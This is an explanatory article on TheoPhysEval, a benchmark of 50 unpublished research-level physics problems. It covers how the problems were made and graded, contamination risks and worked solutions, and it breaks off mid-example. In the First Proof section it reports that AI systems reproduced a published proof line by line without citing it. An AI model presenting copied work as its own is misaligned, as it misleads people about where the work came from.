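# TheoPhysEval: how physicists built and graded a test of 50 unpublished physics problems for GPT-6-Astra

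## What was tested, and the result

TheoPhysEval tests how well AI systems solve theoretical physics problems. It has 50 research-level problems with answers that a computer can check and that, as far as its makers knew, were not public when they ran the test. Thirty-five authors, most of whom contributed problems, submitted the paper describing it, *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), to the preprint server arXiv on 9 October 2026. They ran five AI agents (language models that can use tools) on the whole set twice, once with web search (the "realistic track") and once without it (the "isolated track"). The agents could write and run programs on both tracks.

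GPT-6-Astra, a model that OpenAI released in September 2026, achieved the best result, working inside OpenAI's Codex software. This pairing, "Astra" for short, solved 49 of the 50 problems with web access, at an average cost of under three dollars per problem, and 46 without it. Astra's first score was in the high eighties per cent, according to Suvrat Raju, one of the project's two coordinators, quoted in Tabarrok's *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)* (2026). The score rose to 49 as contributors found errors in their own solutions.

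Astra is a general-purpose model, and nobody tuned it for this test. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists computer use, software engineering and professional work among the model's strengths, and reports a score of 98% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics.

### What theoretical physicists do

Theoretical physicists try to explain the physical world with mathematics, and much of the skill is in deciding what to leave out. *Is Physics Dead?* (Sous, 2026), an essay on AI and physics, gives the example of Robert Laughlin, who set out in 1983 to explain the fractional quantum Hall effect, an odd behaviour of electrons in a thin layer under a strong magnetic field. Solving the problem directly meant tracking a vast number of strongly interacting electrons, which no computer could do. Laughlin instead guessed a formula for the joint state of all the electrons, with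 the right symmetry and behaviour in limiting cases. The guess was correct and won him a Nobel Prize.

According to Chandra and colleagues, physicists construct a theory, find the right questions to ask of it, and turn those questions into concrete calculations, so they face a calculation with a checkable answer only late in the process. TheoPhysEval covers that late stage. The team calls its problems "turn-the-crank" research, which means applying a technique that already works to a case that nobody has published. The answers are sometimes new enough for a modest paper, but none of them is a breakthrough. Without AI, a world expert in the right speciality could solve a typical problem in about a day or less, while an expert from a neighbouring speciality would need considerably longer.

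A test like this is called a benchmark. *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* (Ghosh, ariG23498 and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI evaluation as a set of tasks, a check on the system's answers or actions, and a score. Each of these can go wrong separately. The model may have already seen the tasks, the check may reject a right answer, and people may use a sound score to support a larger claim than it justifies.

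### From chatbot to agent

A chatbot in its simplest form takes a question and writes a reply from what it learned in training. An agent is a language model together with a harness, which is ordinary software that lets the model use tools. The model writes out a command, such as a web search or a program to run. The harness carries out the command and hands the result back to the model as more text, and the model then decides what to do next. The loop goes round until the model commits to an answer. Codex is one such harness, and Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, is another. (The line is blurry in practice, since many consumer chatbots now search the web too.)

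One of the 50 problems shows what the loop is for. It asks for the Page time of a "black string" between two branes in a four-dimensional spacetime. A black string is a black hole drawn out along an extra dimension, branes are membrane-like boundaries, and the Page time is, roughly, when information starts to come back out of a black hole. Chandra and colleagues set out the route they expected a solver to take, and an agent with web access would follow it something like this:

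1. It reads the question, which is deliberately terse and explains none of its terms, and has to recognise which corner of physics the question belongs to.
2. It searches for related work and finds a paper by Geng, Karch and others that solves a similar problem in five dimensions.
3. It rewrites that paper's equations for four dimensions. The change is straightforward but needs care, because some of the five-dimensional formulas no longer hold.
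4. It writes a script, since nobody can solve the resulting equations with pen and paper. The equations misbehave at the end points, so the script has to start slightly away from them with an approximate solution. It then guesses a missing starting value, follows the curve across to the far end, sees how far off it lands, and adjusts the guess.
5. It reads what the script printed. If the program crashed or the curve missed its target, the agent changes the script and runs it again.
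6. It reports one number.

The fifth step is harder than it looks. An agent that writes ordinary software can find its mistakes by running the software's tests, but in theoretical physics a script built on the wrong equation can run smoothly and print a plausible number. Hugging Face, whose *physics-intern* project aims to build an agent for theoretical physics, points out that the field has no reliable signal of a mistake, because there is no experiment to consult, at least at first, and the subject is not formal enough for the proof-checking programs that mathematicians now use.

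Over the 50 problems on the realistic track, Astra read about 36.5 million tokens, the word fragments in which models process text, and wrote about 0.9 million. Most of what it read was text it had already seen, which the harness passes back to the agent as it works. After the initial prompt for each problem, the agent worked on its own, without human hints.

### Why physicists wanted a new test

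Physics has always trained and selected people by setting them problems, and the early AI benchmarks used the same kinds of problems. Some used school word problems, HiPhO took its questions from high school physics olympiads, and UGPhysics covered the undergraduate course. But language models learn from an enormous amount of online text. If that text includes a problem and its solution, a model may answer correctly from memory, and the score alone doesn't show whether it did. This is usually called contamination, meaning that the answers to a test are in a model's training data or somewhere the model can look them up.

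Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, traces TheoPhysEval to an experiment by Raju, of the International Centre for Theoretical Sciences in Bengaluru. Around the spring of 2026, Raju gave a leading model a problem that he had solved but never published. The model got it wrong but did better than he expected, so he decided to repeat the exercise properly with other people's unpublished problems. By September, when he showed preliminary results at a colloquium, leading models could solve about 60% of the problems. The set was still growing then, so the rise from about 60% to 98% is not a clean measure of progress, though it does show how soon models could solve nearly all of the test.

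Two earlier benchmarks had tried to go beyond textbook problems. *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)*, released by Chung, Gao, Kvasiuk and colleagues in February 2025, contains 57 problems that range from undergraduate exercises to research and focus on high-energy theory and cosmology. The problems did not come from public collections. Models did well on the easier ones but failed to solve most of the research-level ones.

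CritPt (Complex Research using Integrated Thinking – Physics Test, pronounced "critical point") followed in September 2025. More than 50 physicists wrote its 71 challenges, each meant to resemble a beginner's small research project, and split them into 190 simpler checkpoints. GPT-5, the best model at the time of release, solved about 5% of the full challenges without tools and about 10% with coding tools.

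A year later, CritPt still looked hard. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Sous, 2026), an expert audit of six physics benchmarks including CritPt, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 32% on it and that GPT-6 Astra did no better. The gap between that result and Astra's 98% on TheoPhysEval is surprising, especially since Chandra and colleagues, who read both sets of problems, judge their own to be more advanced on average. Web search cannot account for much of the gap, because Astra solved 46 of the 50 problems without it. Faults in the older tests are a likelier explanation, since Sous attributes most of the supposed model errors examined in the audit to wrong reference answers, faulty grading or unclear questions.

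### How TheoPhysEval differs

Chandra and colleagues say their collection differs from others because it contains only research-level problems. This difference seems fairly modest. TPBench does include undergraduate exercises, but CritPt's challenges also came from physicists' own unpublished research, and its easier parts are mostly pieces of the harder ones.

The realistic track gives agents all the tools a working physicist would have, which most earlier evaluations did not. An agent can look up the literature, download code and run its own calculations. The track allows this because someone who uses an agent as a research assistant has no reason to switch off the web or make it derive a published formula from scratch.

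The choice of problems probably affects the score most. Makers of benchmarks often try candidate problems on current models and discard those the models solve. If physicists submit 100 problems, a model solves 70, and the organisers keep the other 30, that model starts at or near zero on the finished test. Its score is then a poor guide to how it would do on the next problem a physicist brings. Chandra and colleagues asked contributors for the hardest problems they could come up with, but did not reject a problem merely because an AI could solve it. They wanted a collection representative of the calculations that come up in research. As a result, the best agent scored close to the maximum, and the set can no longer distinguish Astra from anything better.

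The closest comparison named in the TheoPhysEval paper is First Proof, which uses unpublished research-level problems in mathematics. Human experts assess whole proofs in First Proof, while TheoPhysEval automatically grades only final answers. An agent therefore gets no credit for a sound method if an error at the end makes the answer wrong, and it gets full credit for a correct answer even if the argument behind it is weak.

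### What the 50 problems cover

The problems fall under eleven themes, and some are about microbes. Short news accounts have described the set as covering classical physics, quantum mechanics and cosmology, which leaves out much of it.

| Theme | Problems | An example, in plain terms |
|---|---|---|
| Classical physics | 5 | The spacing of early disturbances in a fluid flowing over a flat plate |
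| Stochastic processes and biological physics | 5 | The best strategy for two competing viruses that infect the same bacteria |
| Nonequilibrium statistical mechanics | 3 | How strongly one must shake a model glass before it can stop being frozen |
| Lattice theories | 3 | An energy in the Hubbard model of interacting electrons on a grid |
| Quantum phases of matter | 5 | The critical point of a one-dimensional system of fermions |
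| Electronic structure theory | 4 | A calculation of the electrons in magnesium diboride |
| Quantum field theory | 7 | Dualities, in which two different-looking theories describe the same physics |
| Particle physics | 2 | The rate at which axions, hypothetical particles, turn into light inside a solid |
| Scattering amplitudes | 5 | An infinite series for π |
| Holography and entanglement | 5 | The Page time of a black string |
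| Gravitation and cosmology | 6 | Wormholes in a version of string theory |

The last five rows hold 25 of the 50 problems, so the set leans towards particles, fields and gravity. Chandra and colleagues attribute this partly to whom the organisers knew and partly to quantum field theory supplying hard calculations with checkable answers more readily than many other fields. The lean hardly affects Astra's score. Astra missed only one problem on the realistic track, in classical physics, and would still score 98% if all eleven themes had equal weight. An agent that missed many problems could gain or lose more from the mix.

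The paper is now in its second version, but the only scores on record are still those of the original five agents. The problems are on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, so anyone can test a newer model on them, though a model trained after October 2026 may have been trained on them. Raju told Kagan-Kans that there will be no second edition of the benchmark because contributors had given the hardest problems they could, and anything harder would be open research, for which nobody has an answer key. *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a separate benchmark from November, moves toward open research by asking agents to carry out whole research tasks, from reading the literature to writing a manuscript. No configuration passed more than 46 of its 168 attempts.

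## Who wrote the problems, and in what sense they were unpublished

The TheoPhysEval paper by Chandra and colleagues lists 35 authors, each with one or more of three roles. Contributors supplied problems with their solutions. Moderators adjusted the problems, wrote the test code and ran the agents. Coordinators started the project, recruited the contributors and gave guidance.

| Role | Number | Who |
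|---|---|---|
| Contributor | 32 | Everyone except Mahajan, Sanyal and Netrapalli |
| Moderator | 4 | A. Ramesh Chandra (International Centre for Theoretical Sciences, or ICTS), Aaghaz Mahajan (Tata Institute of Fundamental Research), Ainesh Sanyal (University of Texas at Austin), Mianqi Wang (Kavli IPMU, University of Tokyo) |
| Coordinator | 2 | Suvrat Raju (ICTS), Praneeth Netrapalli (Google DeepMind) |

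Chandra, Wang and Raju, three of the six people who ran or directed the test, also wrote problems for it. This probably matters little, because grading mostly consists of comparing numbers with an answer key, which leaves little room for favouritism.

Netrapalli's job at Google DeepMind is the more obvious conflict of interest. The company makes Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of the five models in the study, and the team did its final runs on Google's cloud machines. But Netrapalli supplied no problems, and Gemini solved 34 of the 50 with web access, far fewer than the OpenAI and Anthropic models. If the connection biased the test, it didn't do so in Google's favour. The study also has a smaller link to OpenAI. Kagan-Kans reports that the company gives one of the contributors, Andreas Karch of the University of Texas at Austin, a free high-tier ChatGPT subscription.

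The way the problems were checked is a bigger weakness than either link. Each contributor solved their own problem, and the moderators then edited it, often adding values so that the answer would be a number. Chandra and colleagues describe no stage at which a second expert solved each problem or checked its solution before the runs. So for many of the answers, the first independent check came from the agents being tested, and it revealed mistakes. Karch told Kagan-Kans that one of the wrong answers was his.

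The team also used Astra, Gemini and Opus (Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code) to write evaluation code, analyse the results and help with the manuscript. This is now ordinary practice, and a script that compares two numbers is easy to inspect, but it means that three of the five agents helped to build or interpret the test they took.

### What the team asked for

Contributors had to meet three conditions:

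1. The problem had to bear on current physics research.
2. It had to have a known solution that was easy to verify and hard to guess.
3. Nobody should be able to look the solution up, in the literature or anywhere else.

The team also asked contributors to hold off publishing their solutions for a while, so that the answers would not leak into the test.

These conditions rule out most of what a working physicist cares about. Someone with a good new result wants to publish it soon, not delay as the team requested, and the team advised people with important results to publish them directly. A good open question fails the second condition because it has no solution yet. That leaves a narrow range of results that count as research but aren't valuable enough for anyone to mind giving them away. Raju, whom Kagan-Kans quotes, said contributors had to either give up a possible publication or do a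 small research project just for the test.

Some contributors used a calculation from their research notes that they had finished but never written up. More often, contributors took a problem from one of their recent papers and changed something in it, such as a parameter or the number of dimensions.

The black-string problem came about in the second way, since Karch and Raju co-wrote the five-dimensional calculation behind it. Another example starts from a 2024 paper by three of the contributors, Saumav Kapoor, Divya Jaganathan and Rama Govindarajan, on how heavy particles move near a pair of rotating vortices. The problem keeps the two vortices but changes how quickly the flow weakens with distance.

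A change like this is much less work for the contributor than for the solver. The contributor only needs to modify the old code or notes. Anyone else has to find the original paper, understand it, rebuild the calculation in detail and then adapt it. Supervisors often set new graduate students exercises of this sort because the student has to learn both the literature and the technique.

It also makes unpublished answers very easy to produce. Anyone can get as many new answers as they want by changing a parameter in a published calculation or putting an untried mass into a textbook formula. So an answer being unpublished is almost no evidence of how hard it is to get. The difficulty depends on how the change affects the calculation, for instance whether some of the old formulas stop working.

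### How personal networks shaped the set

The list of contributors reflects the organisers' personal networks, which are one reason the problems lean towards particles, fields and gravity. According to the affiliations in the paper, 21 of the 32 contributors work at least partly at institutions in India, including eight at ICTS, Raju's institute. The other eleven work in the United States, Japan, Australia and Belgium.

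Because the problems came from a few dozen people, some of them are closely related. The four problems in electronic structure theory form a chain in which each stage uses the output of earlier ones. Three of the seven quantum field theory problems apply the same question to different networks of particles and forces. Three problems concern the same "maple-leaf" lattice, two concern the same modification of electromagnetism, and two more, filed under different themes, start from the same particle collision with the same numbers.

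That makes 14 problems in five families, so the set contains roughly 41 separate starting points rather than 50. The difference hardly matters for Astra, which got nearly everything right, but it can matter a good deal for a weaker agent. On the realistic track, GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, made a sign error early in the electronic structure chain and got all four problems wrong.

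### A new answer from a known method

TheoPhysEval counts a problem as unpublished if, as far as the team knew, its answer was not publicly available when the agents ran. The method, the equations and a full solution to a closely related problem could all be public.

Several questions refer directly to the public material. The vortex problem links to the 2024 paper. A problem about waves near a black-hole-like object names the paper that defines the object, and a reader needs that paper to know what the symbols mean. The team supplied a folder of papers for the electronic structure problems.

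The answers to two problems in the electronic structure chain are "not public" in different senses. The first is to write a program that calculates the electronic structure of single boron and magnesium atoms. This is a standard calculation, and NIST, the US standards institute, publishes the energies of both atoms. The team therefore told agents to check their energies against the NIST table, and instead graded other quantities for the same atoms, such as the density of electrons at the nucleus. Anyone with the right program could calculate these numbers, and very likely some people have, but an agent can't copy them from the table.

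The last problem in the chain applies the agent's program to a crystal found in a computer search for possible structures. The crystal is unpublished and in no public database, and the question includes a warning that there is no value to look up. The physical system is new, although the method dates from the early 1990s.

Among other benchmarks, *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* only excludes problems found in public problem collections, so a research paper may still contain the solution. CritPt is much closer to TheoPhysEval. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes CritPt's problems as unpublished and original.

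A correct answer on TheoPhysEval is good evidence that the agent did a calculation, but poor evidence that it devised the calculation itself. An agent that has found the right paper still has to calculate carefully. On the black-string problem, Gemini and GLM both used formulas from the five-dimensional paper without changing them for four dimensions, and both got the answer wrong.

The weak part of the definition is "as far as the team knew", because a search can't prove that nobody has published an answer. A physicist may also miss a result from a neighbouring field that uses different words for the same thing. Mathematicians had the same problem when they built First Proof.

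### How First Proof handled the same difficulty

First Proof began in February 2026 with ten questions from the research of the mathematicians who organised it. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) required that the answers had never appeared on the internet, in talks or in any public forum. The organisers published the questions with encrypted answers and released the key about a week later. In the meantime, anyone could try the questions with any AI system. The organisers did not grade the attempts, and they said the set was too small to call a benchmark.

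For *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues collected ten new problems from 17 outside mathematicians and ran four AI systems on them themselves. About 30 expert referees then graded the resulting proofs without knowing which system had written them.

| | TheoPhysEval | First Proof, second batch |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 50 problems | 10 problems |
| What had to be unpublished | The answer | The proof |
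| What a solution needs | Careful adaptation of known techniques | A nonstandard insight |
| Contributors' use of AI | Some used AI tools to solve their problems | Forbidden, unless the provider stored no data |
| Outside check of the human solution before testing | None described | One expert referee per solution |
| What the AI system hands in | A final answer | A proof of up to 12 pages |

The contributors were experts who believed their problems were new. Before the main test, they tried their candidate problems on several leading models, partly to find out whether a nearby proof already existed. In two cases they were mistaken, and the trial gave the organisers a reason to drop the problem. In one, the model's response immediately reduced the problem to a result in the literature. In the other, a search by a language model found a reference from which the answer followed quickly.

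Chandra and colleagues describe no comparable screening. It would not be surprising if one or two of the 50 problems had already been solved elsewhere. The risk is smaller for numerical answers than for theorems, because an earlier paper might well contain the general formula but is unlikely to contain the number for the exact parameters in the question.

An unpublished problem can still resemble a published one. Richard Schwartz, who contributed the second of the ten First Proof problems, had already published a solution to an analogous problem. Three of the four systems solved the new problem, all by translating the old proof. Several of the solutions followed the wording of Schwartz's earlier paper, in places line by line, and reused its labels without citing it. Abouzaid and colleagues remark that a human who submitted such work would be accused of plagiarism. They also found that the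 systems generally did best on problems whose structure resembled published results.

This was the case for one of the ten problems in First Proof, whereas adapting a published calculation was the more common way of making a problem in TheoPhysEval. The physics set therefore has many problems of the kind AI systems seem to be best at, and equally unpublished problems that didn't closely resemble published work might well have produced lower scores. It is hard to guess how much lower, because First Proof tested models from the spring of 2026, before Astra existed, and asked for complete proofs.

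For the same reason, the headline results are hard to compare. At least one system produced an acceptable proof for seven of the ten problems in the second batch, but *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in research mathematics, cautions that this total combines the successes of all four systems, so no single system scored 70%. A third batch followed on 14 October 2026, five days after Chandra and colleagues submitted their paper. It had five systems and allowed human solutions of up to twelve pages, compared with eight in the second batch and about five in the first.

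First Proof was also stricter about ties to industry. Contributors to the second batch had to promise not to work or consult for AI companies from March to September 2026, a rule that would have excluded Netrapalli. But the project did accept unrestricted donations from Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Contributors who used AI

Chandra and colleagues disclose that some TheoPhysEval contributors used AI tools to help solve their own problems. They concede that the set fails a stricter test of being "untouched by AI" and that they cannot rule out leaks. They do not say how many problems this affects.

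A problem could leak if a contributor worked through it with a chatbot and the company kept the conversation and later trained a model on it. Turning off data sharing reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. When the First Proof organisers tried out their first questions with sharing turned off, they noted that Google would still keep the conversations for three days and OpenAI for thirty, so for the second batch they allowed only services that stored nothing.

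Leaks are nevertheless a poor explanation for Astra's score, partly because several of the contributors' original answers were wrong and Astra's were right. A model repeating a leaked solution would have repeated its mistake. This argument covers only the problems with faulty solutions, which are also the ones Astra most clearly had to work out for itself.

The results from the other companies' models also suggest that leaks don't explain the scores. A conversation with ChatGPT goes to OpenAI, not to Anthropic. Yet of the 49 problems that Astra solved with web access, Opus solved 48 on at least one of the two tracks. The exception is a problem about an infinite series for π, which no other agent solved on either track. To account for the scores, leaks would have had to reach two competing companies and cover much the same problems. Material on the open web could reach both companies, such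 as an old paper or lecture notes that the contributor didn't know about.

Contributors' use of AI raises a second worry besides leaks, which is that the answer key may not be independent of the systems it grades. If a contributor relied on a language model for a difficult step and the model got it wrong, a newer model might make the same mistake, and the grader would mark the wrong answer correct. The corrections to the key are somewhat reassuring, because they show that contributors and agents often disagreed when there was a mistake to find. But a mistake that both share produces no disagreement, so nobody has a reason to look for it. An independent expert solution would be the natural safeguard, at least for the problems on which contributors used AI.

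### When the answers became public

One answer became public soon after the runs ended. Problem 10a asks what fraction of the energy passes through an interface between two quantum systems, using a gravitational description. A solution appeared in a preprint by Arav, Bertrand and colleagues, as part of a broader study of such interfaces. None of them contributed to TheoPhysEval, so the request to delay publication did not apply to them.

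The preprint dates from September 2026, and Anthropic released Opus 5.5, one of the models in the study, on 22 September. So the runs probably finished no more than about a week before the solution came out.

This does not undermine the reported scores. All five agents solved 10a with web access, and four solved it without. But it shows that problems of this type may not stay unpublished for long, because when a calculation is a small step from recent work, another group may be about to do it too. Chandra and colleagues expect solutions to more of their problems to appear soon.

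The team then published the rest of the answers itself. The paper prints the questions, and the Hugging Face release includes the exact prompts, the test configuration and the reference answers. Readers can therefore inspect any problem they find suspicious and might catch errors that the team missed. But the release also weakens the test for later models, because they may have trained on the answers, and an agent with web access can search for a problem and find its answer.

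*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026), a project on checking proofs by machine, reused First Proof's second batch. Its agents were meant to search the web, but the referees' reports they were supposed to match were now online. The researchers therefore blocked GitHub and the First Proof website and audited the list of sites the agents visited. Anyone who repeats the realistic track of TheoPhysEval will need similar precautions, which will make it a little less realistic. The isolated track prevents look-ups but can't remove what a model learned in training.

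Keeping the problems secret would have avoided this. The mathematics benchmark FrontierMath keeps nearly all its problems private so that it can be used for longer. But outsiders have to take the problems' quality largely on trust, and, as Abouzaid and colleagues point out, OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to some of its problems and solutions.

TheoPhysEval has an easier remedy, at least for the problems that began as variations on a published calculation. A contributor who still has working code could change the parameters again and get a new answer, often within minutes. This would defeat a model that had only memorised the released numbers. A model that had learned the method could still solve the new version, but the original definition of "unpublished" never excluded problems with a known method.

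## What a research-level problem looks like, worked through

Chandra and colleagues use "research-level" to mean "turn-the-crank" work, with a typical problem taking a world expert about a day or less. Being unpublished isn't enough to make a problem research-level, because an unpublished answer can be very easy to get.

The one-day figure is an estimate. No group of physicists sat the test, so there is no human score to compare with Astra's 49 out of 50, and the paper gives a measured time for just one problem, the black string. Kagan-Kans also says about a day, but apparently got the figure from the team. A human baseline would have been hard to arrange. Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the set, so it would have taken several experts in each speciality, all working without AI.

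Typical problems also vary widely. On the realistic track, Astra used about 120,000 tokens on a problem about microbes, 520,000 on the black string problem, and an average of nearly 2 million on each of four linked problems about electrons in atoms and crystals. Tokens are a crude measure of work, but a gap this large probably means that some problems required more work than others.

### Finding a rare microbe

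Problem 2a, on microbes, is one of the few that a reader can follow from start to finish with university mathematics. The task is to find how large a sample must be to have a 95% chance of catching at least one cell of a species whose numbers fluctuate. The paper prints the question without a solution, so the working below is independent of the contributor's.

The population $X_t$ follows the equation

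$$dX_t = X_t\left[1-\left(\frac{X_t}{K}\right)^{\theta}\right]dt + \sqrt{\sigma}\,X_t\,dW_t .$$

The first term describes growth. A small population grows exponentially, then more slowly as it approaches $K$, where growth stops. The number $\theta$ (theta) sets how sharply crowding takes effect. Setting $\theta=1$ gives ordinary logistic growth, while at $\theta=2$ crowding has less effect at low numbers and a sharper effect at high ones. The last term describes noise from the environment, where $W_t$ is Brownian motion, the standard model of a random path. The noise is proportional to $X_t$ because good or bad conditions affect every cell alike.

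The solver must compare two species, one with $\theta=1$ and one with $\theta=2$, choosing $K$ and $\sigma$ in each case so that the population has a long-run mean of 1 and a variance of 1. The species then look the same to anyone who records only the mean and variance. The solver must find how much larger a sample the species with $\theta=2$ requires.

The first step is to find how often the population takes each value in the long run. Let $p(x)$ be the probability density of the value $x$. Once the density has settled down, the flow of probability due to growth must exactly cancel the flow due to noise:

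$$x\left[1-\left(\frac{x}{K}\right)^{\theta}\right]p(x) = \frac{1}{2}\frac{d}{dx}\left[\sigma x^2 p(x)\right].$$

This is a first-order equation for the quantity $\sigma x^2p(x)$, and integrating it once gives

$$p(x) \propto x^{2/\sigma-2}\exp\left[-\frac{2}{\sigma\theta}\left(\frac{x}{K}\right)^{\theta}\right].$$

The total probability is finite only if $\sigma<2$. With stronger noise, the population collapses towards zero, so the question restricts $\sigma$ to values below 2.

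For $\theta=1$ the density is a gamma distribution, whose variance divided by its squared mean is $1/(2/\sigma-1)$. Setting this to 1 gives $\sigma=1$. The mean is then $K/2$, and setting it to 1 gives $K=2$. The density reduces to the exponential $p(x)=e^{-x}$.

Now comes the sampling. If the population is at $x$, a sample of volume $V$ contains a random number of cells with mean $Vx$. The count follows the Poisson distribution, which describes cells scattered independently of one another, so the chance of finding none is $e^{-Vx}$. Averaging over the fluctuations, the chance of missing the species is

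$$\int_0^\infty e^{-Vx}e^{-x}\,dx=\frac{1}{1+V}.$$

The chance of detecting it is therefore $V/(1+V)$, which reaches 95% at $V_1=19$.

The case $\theta=2$ takes more work because the numbers no longer come out whole. With the shorthand $a=2/\sigma-1$ and $b=1/(\sigma K^2)$, the density is proportional to $x^{a-1}e^{-bx^2}$, and its moments are

$$\langle X^n\rangle = b^{-n/2}\,\frac{\Gamma\left(\frac{a+n}{2}\right)}{\Gamma\left(\frac{a}{2}\right)},$$

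where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial to numbers that are not whole. A mean of 1 and a variance of 1 require $\langle X\rangle=1$ and $\langle X^2\rangle=2$. Dividing the second moment by the square of the first removes $b$ and leaves one equation for $a$:

$$\frac{a}{2}\,\frac{\Gamma\left(\frac{a}{2}\right)^2}{\Gamma\left(\frac{a+1}{2}\right)^2}=2 .$$

A computer, or a patient person with a table of gamma functions, finds $a\approx0.589$. It follows that $\sigma\approx1.26$ and $K\approx2.32$.

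The last step is to find the volume $V_2$ at which the average of $e^{-Vx}$ falls to 0.05. For a large sample, only the density near zero matters, and the average is very nearly $0.565\,V^{-0.589}$. Setting this to 0.05 gives $V_2\approx61.3$. The ratio $V_2/V_1$ is about 3.23, or 3.2 to the required one decimal place.

| | $\theta=1$ | $\theta=2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Noise strength $\sigma$ | 1 | 1.26 |
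| Crowding level $K$ | 2 | 2.32 |
| Share of time below a hundredth of the mean | 1.0% | 4.2% |
| Sample volume for 95% detection | 19 | 61.3 |

The third row explains the last row. Strong crowding keeps the population from growing large, so it takes more noise to produce a variance of 1, and the extra noise drives the population close to zero more often, which is when a sample misses it. A solver who ignored the fluctuations and used the mean population would find that a volume of only about 3 is enough for either species, and would answer that the ratio is 1.

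The problem fits the team's definition because it combines standard techniques in a new way. But an expert in random processes seems very unlikely to need a whole day for it, and all five agents solved it on both tracks. A solver can also make a mistake and still get the right final answer. For example, if they drop the square root and treat the noise as $\sigma X_t$, their $\sigma$ will be wrong, but matching the mean and variance compensates for the error, and the ratio still comes out at 3.2.

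### The Page time of a black string

Problem 10d, on black strings, is closer to what most physicists would recognise as current research. It is two sentences long and means very little to anyone outside the field, so most of the explanation has to come before the calculation.

Black holes give off radiation that is entangled with the hole, meaning the two have correlations that nobody could detect by examining either one alone. Physicists measure how entangled they are using the entanglement entropy. In the 1990s Don Page argued that if black holes obey ordinary quantum mechanics, the entropy of the radiation must rise and then fall as the hole evaporates. The graph of this entropy against time is called the Page curve, and the time when the entropy starts to fall is the Page time.

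The black string in the problem is in equilibrium with its surroundings rather than evaporating, so its entropy rises for a while and then levels off at the Page time. The calculation comes from *Information Transfer with a Gravitating Bath*, by Geng, Karch and colleagues (2020). Their curve tracks the entanglement between two parts of a system that is in equilibrium as a whole, and they caution that it is not the curve of an evaporating black hole.

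They calculate the entropy using holography, the idea that a theory with gravity in some space can be equivalent to a theory without gravity on the edge of that space. In that case, an entropy on the edge is proportional to the area of a surface inside the space. If several surfaces qualify, the smallest one gives the entropy. A hard question about quantum entanglement then becomes a question about finding a surface of least area, like the shape a soap film settles into.

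In the black-string geometry, two branes spread out from a shared edge called the defect. Gravity switches off at the defect, so physicists can divide what lives there into a left part and a right part and ask how entangled they are. Two kinds of surface compete:

- The Hartman–Maldacena surface runs from the defect through the horizon to a twin defect on the other side. The space behind the horizon stretches as time passes, and the surface grows with it.
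- An island surface runs from the defect to one of the branes and meets it at a right angle. It stays outside the horizon and never changes.

If the branes lean at small enough angles, the Hartman–Maldacena surface starts out smaller than the island surface, so it sets the entropy, which rises as the surface grows. Once it outgrows the island surface, the island surface sets the entropy, which then stays constant. Finding the Page time means calculating the initial difference between the two areas and how long the Hartman–Maldacena surface takes to grow by that amount.

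### From five dimensions to four

Geng and colleagues wrote many of their equations for any number of dimensions but did their numerical work mainly in five. The problem asks for four. In their coordinates, $u$ measures distance from the defect along a brane, $\mu$ is an angle that runs from one brane to the other, and a factor $h(u)$ vanishes at the horizon. Putting the new dimension into the general formulas changes several things:

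| With the horizon at $u=1$ | Five dimensions | Four dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon factor $h(u)$ | $1-u^3$ | $1-u^2$ |
| Temperature | $3/(4\pi)$ | $1/(2\pi)$ |
| Weight in the area formula | $1/(u\sin\mu)^3$ | $1/(u\sin\mu)^2$ |
| Finite part of the Hartman–Maldacena area at the start | about 0.35 | 0 |
| Largest brane angle with an ordinary island surface | about 57° | about 37° |

The temperature row shows why the question uses such odd units. A temperature of $1/(2\pi)$ puts the horizon exactly at $u=1$ in four dimensions, and an agent that kept the five-dimensional formula would put it somewhere else. An agent could also go wrong on the fourth row by copying the five-dimensional paper's finished formula for the value behind the 0.35.

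The brane angle can also mislead a solver. The question puts both branes at $\pi/10$, or 18°, one of the angles for which Geng and colleagues plotted Page curves in five dimensions. A careless solver could read off a Page time for the right angle in the wrong dimension. The question also measures the angle "from the vertical", which depends on how one draws the picture. If the vertical were the line midway between the branes, each brane would be at 72° in the paper's convention, well above the 37° limit. The entropy would then be constant and there would be no Page time to find, so a solver needs to understand the physics to interpret the angle.

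### Shooting at the defect

The next step is to find the shape of the island surface. A computer can easily trace a curve from its differential equation, given the starting point and slope. Here the solver knows only the slope at the brane, which the surface must meet at a right angle, and only the position at the defect. This makes it a boundary-value problem.

The shooting method solves it by guessing and adjusting, and here the guess is the curve's starting point on the brane. If that point is too far down the brane, the curve passes over the defect and lands on the far side. If the point is too near the defect, the curve lands on the side where it started.

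The problem at the end points, called a singularity, also affects the areas, because both surfaces have infinite area near the defect. The infinite parts are identical, so the difference is finite, but a computer can't subtract one infinity from another. The solver again has to stop a little short of the defect and approximate the rest.

The next step is to find the time. Geng and colleagues describe the growing Hartman–Maldacena surface with a single constant, and each value of the constant gives both a time and an area. The solver adjusts the constant until the growth makes up the original difference. The formula for the time has its own singularity at the horizon, where very large contributions from just outside and just inside have to cancel. The solver also has to account for a factor of two. The Hartman–Maldacena surface has a half on each side of the horizon, so the whole surface should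 be compared with two island surfaces, or one half with one island.

Raju took about a day to adapt the old calculation and get the new answer, but he had co-written the original. Chandra and colleagues estimate that before modern agents, only a small number of experts had both the physics and the numerical skill for the problem, and that they would have needed several days to rebuild the old calculation and do the new one.

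### A game with three holes

Problem 2d requires no physics literature, although the team files it under stochastic processes and biological physics. Two players sit in two of three holes. Each knows their own hole but not the other's. They take turns ordering an air strike on any hole, including their own, where the strike does not harm them. Whoever hits the other player wins. The task is to find each player's best strategy and chance of winning.

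Suppose player 1 never fires at their own hole, since doing so looks like a wasted turn. Their first shot then hits half the time. When it misses, player 2 knows that player 1 must be in the hole that was neither fired at nor occupied by player 2, and wins on the next shot. Each player therefore has a 50% chance of winning.

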